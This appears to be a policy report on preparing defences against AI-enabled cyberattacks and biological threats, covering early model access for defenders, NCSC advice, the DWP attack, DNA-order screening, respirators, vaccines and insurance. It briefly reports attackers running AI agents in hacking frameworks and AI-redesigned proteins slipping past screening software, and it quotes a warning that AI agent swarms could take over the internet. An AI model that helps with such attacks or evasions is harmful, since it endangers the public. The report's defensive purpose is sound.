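Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Defenders can use that time only if they get the closed model early. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including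 some in every major operating system and web browser.

The developer supplied the number of flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and when Anthropic announced the project, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. If a model finds 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can fix 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month, and a model that found more flaws would make it grow faster.

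Automatically repairing software flaws could help limit the damage. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix such flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Real flaws may be harder to fix, because nobody knows in advance what a correct repair looks like.

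Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a similar effort called Project DROMOS. It uses frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Most organizations don't write their own software, so they benefit from early access only when a supplier issues a fix and they install it. The NCSC expects well-resourced organizations to gain the most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The British government has set up a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a basic security certificate for smaller firms.

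### Faster fixes and isolated systems

Defenders sometimes move quickly. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. But defenders are more often slow, and the NCSC found that even intruders linked to foreign states often exploited flaws that already had a fix.

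Many attacks don't need a software flaw. Since September, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use automated frameworks, which connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools and let the models plan, try and adjust an attack. Several of these frameworks began as legitimate products for testing a company's security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals often combine the frameworks with open-weight models and mostly use them to look for default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems.

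The NCSC published eight pieces of advice on these attacks on 24 November. It tells organizations to:

- list everything they expose to the internet, and close off whatever the public doesn't need;
- harden and repair the systems that have to stay reachable;
- limit how many requests an account can make, and challenge suspected bots;
- keep detailed logs, and plant decoys that no legitimate user would touch.

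A decoy warns the defender and uses up the attacker's time and computing budget. An organization could do much of this within weeks using products it already owns.

Old systems take longer to secure. Some industrial equipment in the energy sector was designed before anyone expected to connect it to the internet, and its makers may no longer issue updates. The owner can isolate this equipment until it is replaced. Dividing a network into zones also limits how far an intruder can spread. An intruder who can move freely through a network of 10,000 computers can reach all of them. If the owner divides the network into 20 zones of 500, and the intruder has a 10% chance of crossing into each of the other 19, he reaches 1,450 computers on average.

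Replacing old equipment can take years, but neglecting it can affect physical systems as well as data. British meat suppliers reported that their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers targeted software that supermarkets across Europe use, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

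The UK's Department for Work and Pensions pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. On the night of 26 November 2026, it detected an attack and took several online services down as a precaution. They included the portals for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and personal independence payment, a disability benefit. Two days later, the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorized access.

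The Universal Credit portal came back online on Wednesday 2 December, about six days after the cyber attack on the DWP. People making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or at a Jobcentre, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the state pension and child maintenance platforms returned a week after the attack, while the department was still working to restore full service.

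The department continued its regular payments throughout. It makes about 2.5 million a day, worth £1.3 billion, and it saw no sign that the attack had caused the delays some people reported. It promised to backdate late claims where appropriate and not to penalize anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. The arrangements therefore worked much better for people already receiving money than for someone who had just lost a job and needed to apply.

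The public doesn't know which defence failed, because the department hasn't said how the attacker got in or how far he went. ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio, who praised the quick shutdown but said such precautions are often a "symptom of limited containment". If an organization can't tell how far an intruder has moved through a large network of old, connected systems, it has to switch off services that may be unaffected. Illumio has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells products that divide networks into zones, but the reasoning is sound.

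AI's role is also uncertain. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attacker had used AI tools, and that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this isn't a completed forensic finding. The government has not named the tools, the methods or the culprit. Nobody has established whether the attacker used an open-weight model or a jailbroken commercial one, or whether the attack would have failed without AI, so it can't yet be counted as a failure of AI regulation.

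Burnham also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some of the increase could come from organizations looking harder for signs of AI. Burnham ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. Ten days before the attack, a House of Lords committee had called the government's resilience plans outdated.

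### Manual fallbacks and tested recovery

A fallback has to handle everyone who will need it. About 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit. If 1% of them phoned on the same day and each call took 15 minutes, the calls would take 21,000 hours, a full working day for about 3,000 staff. DWP asked people to call only if their problem was urgent, and it moved extra staff to the phones. A department could work out how many staff it would need and train them in advance.

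Households can prepare too. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A second account helps if only one bank fails, but much less if both fail because they depend on the same cloud company, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Recovery depends on backups that the attacker can't reach, so an organization needs at least one copy disconnected from its network. It also needs to practise rebuilding a whole service from that copy, because a backup can turn out to be incomplete or take weeks to load. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions said that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk for its customers. An intruder who is still inside the network could also attack the restored systems.

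The United States' national plan for severe cyberattacks dates from 2016. It ranks incidents from level 0 (white) to level 5 (black), which means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *ΗΠΑ: Πώς θα αντιδράσουν σε κυβερνοεπίθεση επιπέδου «Black»* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Newsweek, describes how officials would handle a black-level attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update to the plan in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025, but still describes the update as a draft.

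Under the draft, CISA gives technical help, the Justice Department and the FBI investigate, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. Private companies would mostly manage their own recovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. This is a serious limit, because private companies run many of the country's hospitals, banks and power stations. CISA says the plan isn't a step-by-step manual, so operators need their own plans for details such as which generator to start first.

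### Screening DNA orders

Researchers buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. A screening system compares each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff review any match and check who the customer is. Screening is avoidance in the strict sense, because it denies an attacker a material that no chatbot can supply.

In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft scientists, reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins and had run tens of thousands of the designs through the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. The software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

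In 2023, MIT researchers tested the companies themselves. With the FBI's approval, they sent 38 providers orders that careful screening should have stopped, and 36 shipped the material. Good software evidently isn't enough if companies don't use it or don't follow up on its warnings. As with chatbots, a determined buyer needs only one careless seller, so voluntary screening by the best companies leaves a large gap.

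Screening DNA orders is cheap. Two nonprofits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, give away the software, so the main expense is staff to review the matches. Slow lawmaking has delayed screening. An American framework from 2024 applied only to buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

### Finding an outbreak early

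Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a health agency that finds an outbreak two weeks sooner faces about one twenty-fifth as many infections. Doctors may not notice a new disease among ordinary coughs and fevers, so some agencies also test sewage, which contains traces of viruses from people who never see a doctor.

Most sewage programmes test for particular known viruses and could miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample, but it costs more and produces so much data that a rare virus is hard to find. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was spending about $125 million a year on its sewage programme, and the White House proposed cutting that to about $25 million. An agency can add sites to an existing programme within months, but a new kind of test takes longer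 because the agency must learn what a normal sample looks like before it can recognize an abnormal one.

### Respirators and clean air

Respirators and air filters work against almost any airborne disease, so governments can buy them before knowing what an attacker might release. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters cost roughly $30 each, so buying them for 10 million health, food, power and water workers would cost about $300 million.

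Governments that wait until a pandemic to buy protective equipment pay far more. Britain spent £12 billion on protective equipment in the first year of COVID-19 and lost about three-quarters of it to inflated prices and items that didn't meet requirements, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Stockpiles also need upkeep. The United States released about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived.

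Clean air protects people who aren't wearing anything. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of infection is:

1 − e⁻ᵈ

Here d is the dose a person breathes in, measured so that a dose of 1 infects about 63% of people. In a well-mixed room, the dose is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If 20% of the people in a classroom would have caught a disease, doubling the clean air would reduce this to about 11%, and supplying five times as much would reduce it to about 4%. The model doesn't cover two people talking face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before it mixes with the room's air.

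A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars and needs no building work, while new ventilation for a whole country's schools and hospitals would take many years. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light might do more than filters. In a 2022 experiment by Eadie and colleagues, the lamps removed about 98% of the live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, though researchers are still studying the lamps' long-term effects on people and indoor air.

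### Rapid vaccines

Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. It asked for $3.5 billion to fund a five-year plan that began in 2022. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that a vaccine within 100 days, together with more manufacturing capacity around the world, would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19.

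Meeting the target requires prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, trial sites with staff already in place, and factories that can switch products. All of these take years to build. Even then, people would have to rely on respirators, clean air and distance from one another for the first three months.

### Which measures can be ready in time

The adaptation buffer, Toner's term for the warning time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, may last only months. If a protective measure takes longer to build than the buffer lasts, work on it has to begin before the threat is visible. With six months' warning, work on a measure that takes two years to build has to start 18 months before anyone sees the danger.

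The past lag between open-weight models and the leading models suggests that, at some point between January and August 2027, an open-weight model could match the hacking ability of the AI systems that passed AISI's Zero Energy test. An organization that starts in December 2026 could close exposed services, check its backups and hold an exercise before then. It could probably isolate its most important old systems by the summer. A two-year project to replace them would finish in December 2028, at least 16 months too late.

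Biological defenses also differ in how long they take to put in place. DNA companies can install better screening software within weeks, and governments can order respirators and portable filters within months if they aren't competing with every other country for the same supplies. Work on vaccine factories, new ventilation systems and sewage sequencing has to begin before anyone has identified a specific threat. These projects also protect against natural pandemics, so a government can justify them without a forecast about AI.

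Partial progress also helps. If the 50 largest of a country's 500 hospitals treat a third of its patients, protecting those 50 does more than a tenth of the useful work. The order of work therefore matters a great deal when the time available is uncertain.

### Compensation and public backstops

Bernardi and colleagues count compensation as a remedy because it spreads the cost of an attack. It can also make people act sooner. Britain pays farmers for healthy birds that officials cull during a bird flu outbreak, but not for birds that have already died, so a farmer who reports the disease early loses less. Sick pay works similarly in a human epidemic because it lets people afford to stay at home.

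Private insurers cover ordinary cyberattacks but struggle to cover very large ones. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim each year and the insurer pays close to $1 billion, which it can collect in premiums. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that one attack hits all 10,000 customers, the average yearly loss is still $1 billion, but in the year of the attack the insurer owes $100 billion and goes bankrupt.

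Insurers exclude some losses from cyberattacks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Investigators may take months to identify an attacker, and until they do, a victim might not know whether its policy applies.

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses above a set level. The American terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until combined payments by the government and insurers reach $100 billion in a year. It covers some cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies them as terrorism, so an attack by an ordinary extortion gang might not qualify. The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

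Governments improvise aid when they have no standing scheme. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover lost more than $260 million directly in a 2025 cyberattack that also hit its suppliers. About four weeks after the attack began, the British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to support the company's supply chain. A small supplier can run out of money sooner than that. A scheme with published rules could pay faster and limit moral hazard by requiring basic security and leaving each company with part of its loss.

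Some estimates of possible damage are well above the American cap. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also quotes Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called the scenario "far-fetched". No scheme can compensate people for mass deaths, so backstops help far more after a cyberattack than after a pandemic.

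### Whether attack outpaces defence

All this preparation could be futile if AI helps attackers more than defenders. A defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in and can use a new model the day he gets it.

In cybersecurity, the NCSC has so far seen attackers use AI in real incidents, but never to carry out a fundamentally new kind of attack, according to techUK. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so familiar protections still work. A software supplier can also write one fix and send it to millions of customers, an advantage few other fields share.

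The main difficulty is that defenders must make sure their AI agents don't crash the systems they protect, such as a hospital's computers, while criminals don't have to worry about the damage their agents do. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, as calling it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence might therefore struggle to keep up. He proposes automating the least risky actions first, such as advising a human analyst, and doing research to prove which other actions are safe.

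ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Britain is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, and £70 million on a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyberattacks cost British organizations almost $20 billion a year, so a 1% reduction would repay both sums within a year. But Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, and attackers already have their tools. Well-run organizations will probably keep up, but those with old systems and small budgets will probably need help to do so.

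Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because nobody can deliver a fix to millions of people overnight. A vaccine takes months even when everything goes well, and people have to agree to take it. Meanwhile, a contagious virus spreads by itself, whereas most cyberattacks need the attacker to keep working or the flaw to stay unpatched.

Some of the evidence is also encouraging. The laboratory trial described earlier suggests that the physical work was still an obstacle for beginners using 2025 models, and screening adds another. A good filter catches an airborne virus even if its genes have been redesigned. Health agencies contained the 2003 SARS outbreak at about 8,000 cases without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating patients. But they had an unusual advantage because people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill. COVID-19 often spread before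 symptoms appeared, and the same methods failed to contain it in most countries.

The objection is therefore stronger in biology, but it applies mainly to measures that begin after a pathogen is released. It is a reason to spend more on screening, respirators and clean air, which work without identifying the pathogen first, and to keep dangerous biological help out of published models for as long as possible. In cybersecurity, where recovery is usually possible, backups and fallbacks deserve a larger share of the money.

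### Measures, lead times and costs

The lead times below are judgements unless the text above gives a measured or official figure, and they assume that money is available.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Responsible body | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model access for defenders | Weeks | Up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing | AI developers | Available to selected organizations |
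| Closing exposed services and replacing weak passwords | Days to weeks | Mostly staff time | Every organization | NCSC advice published in November 2026 |
| Isolating old systems | Months | Varies | System owners | Uneven |
| Replacing old systems | Years | No overall figure | System owners | Slow |
| Manual fallbacks and tested recovery | Weeks to months | Staff, spare equipment and exercises | Operators of essential services | DWP payments continued, but portals were down for about six days or more |
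| Automated national cyber defence | Years | £60 million for Cyber Shield's first phase | NCSC and industry | Five-year programme announced in 2026 |
| National plan for severe cyberattacks | Months to update | Mostly staff time | CISA, FBI and intelligence agencies | US plan from 2016, with a draft update from 2024 |
| DNA-order screening | Weeks for software, a year or more for a law | Free software, plus staff to review matches | DNA companies and legislatures | Good tools, uneven use |
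| Sewage surveillance | Months to expand, longer for new methods | About $125 million a year in the US in 2025 | Health agencies | Mostly looks for known viruses |
| Respirator stockpile | Months, if bought before a crisis | $300 million for 10 million workers (illustrative) | Governments and employers | Ran short in 2020 |
| Cleaner indoor air | Weeks for portable filters, years for ventilation | A few hundred dollars per portable filter | Building owners | Technology available, use uneven |
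| Rapid vaccines | Years to prepare, then a target of 100 days | $3.5 billion for CEPI's five-year plan | CEPI, governments and manufacturers | 326 days for COVID-19 |
| Public insurance backstop | A year or more | Depends on losses | Finance ministries and legislatures | US terrorism scheme covers some cyberattacks until the end of 2027 |
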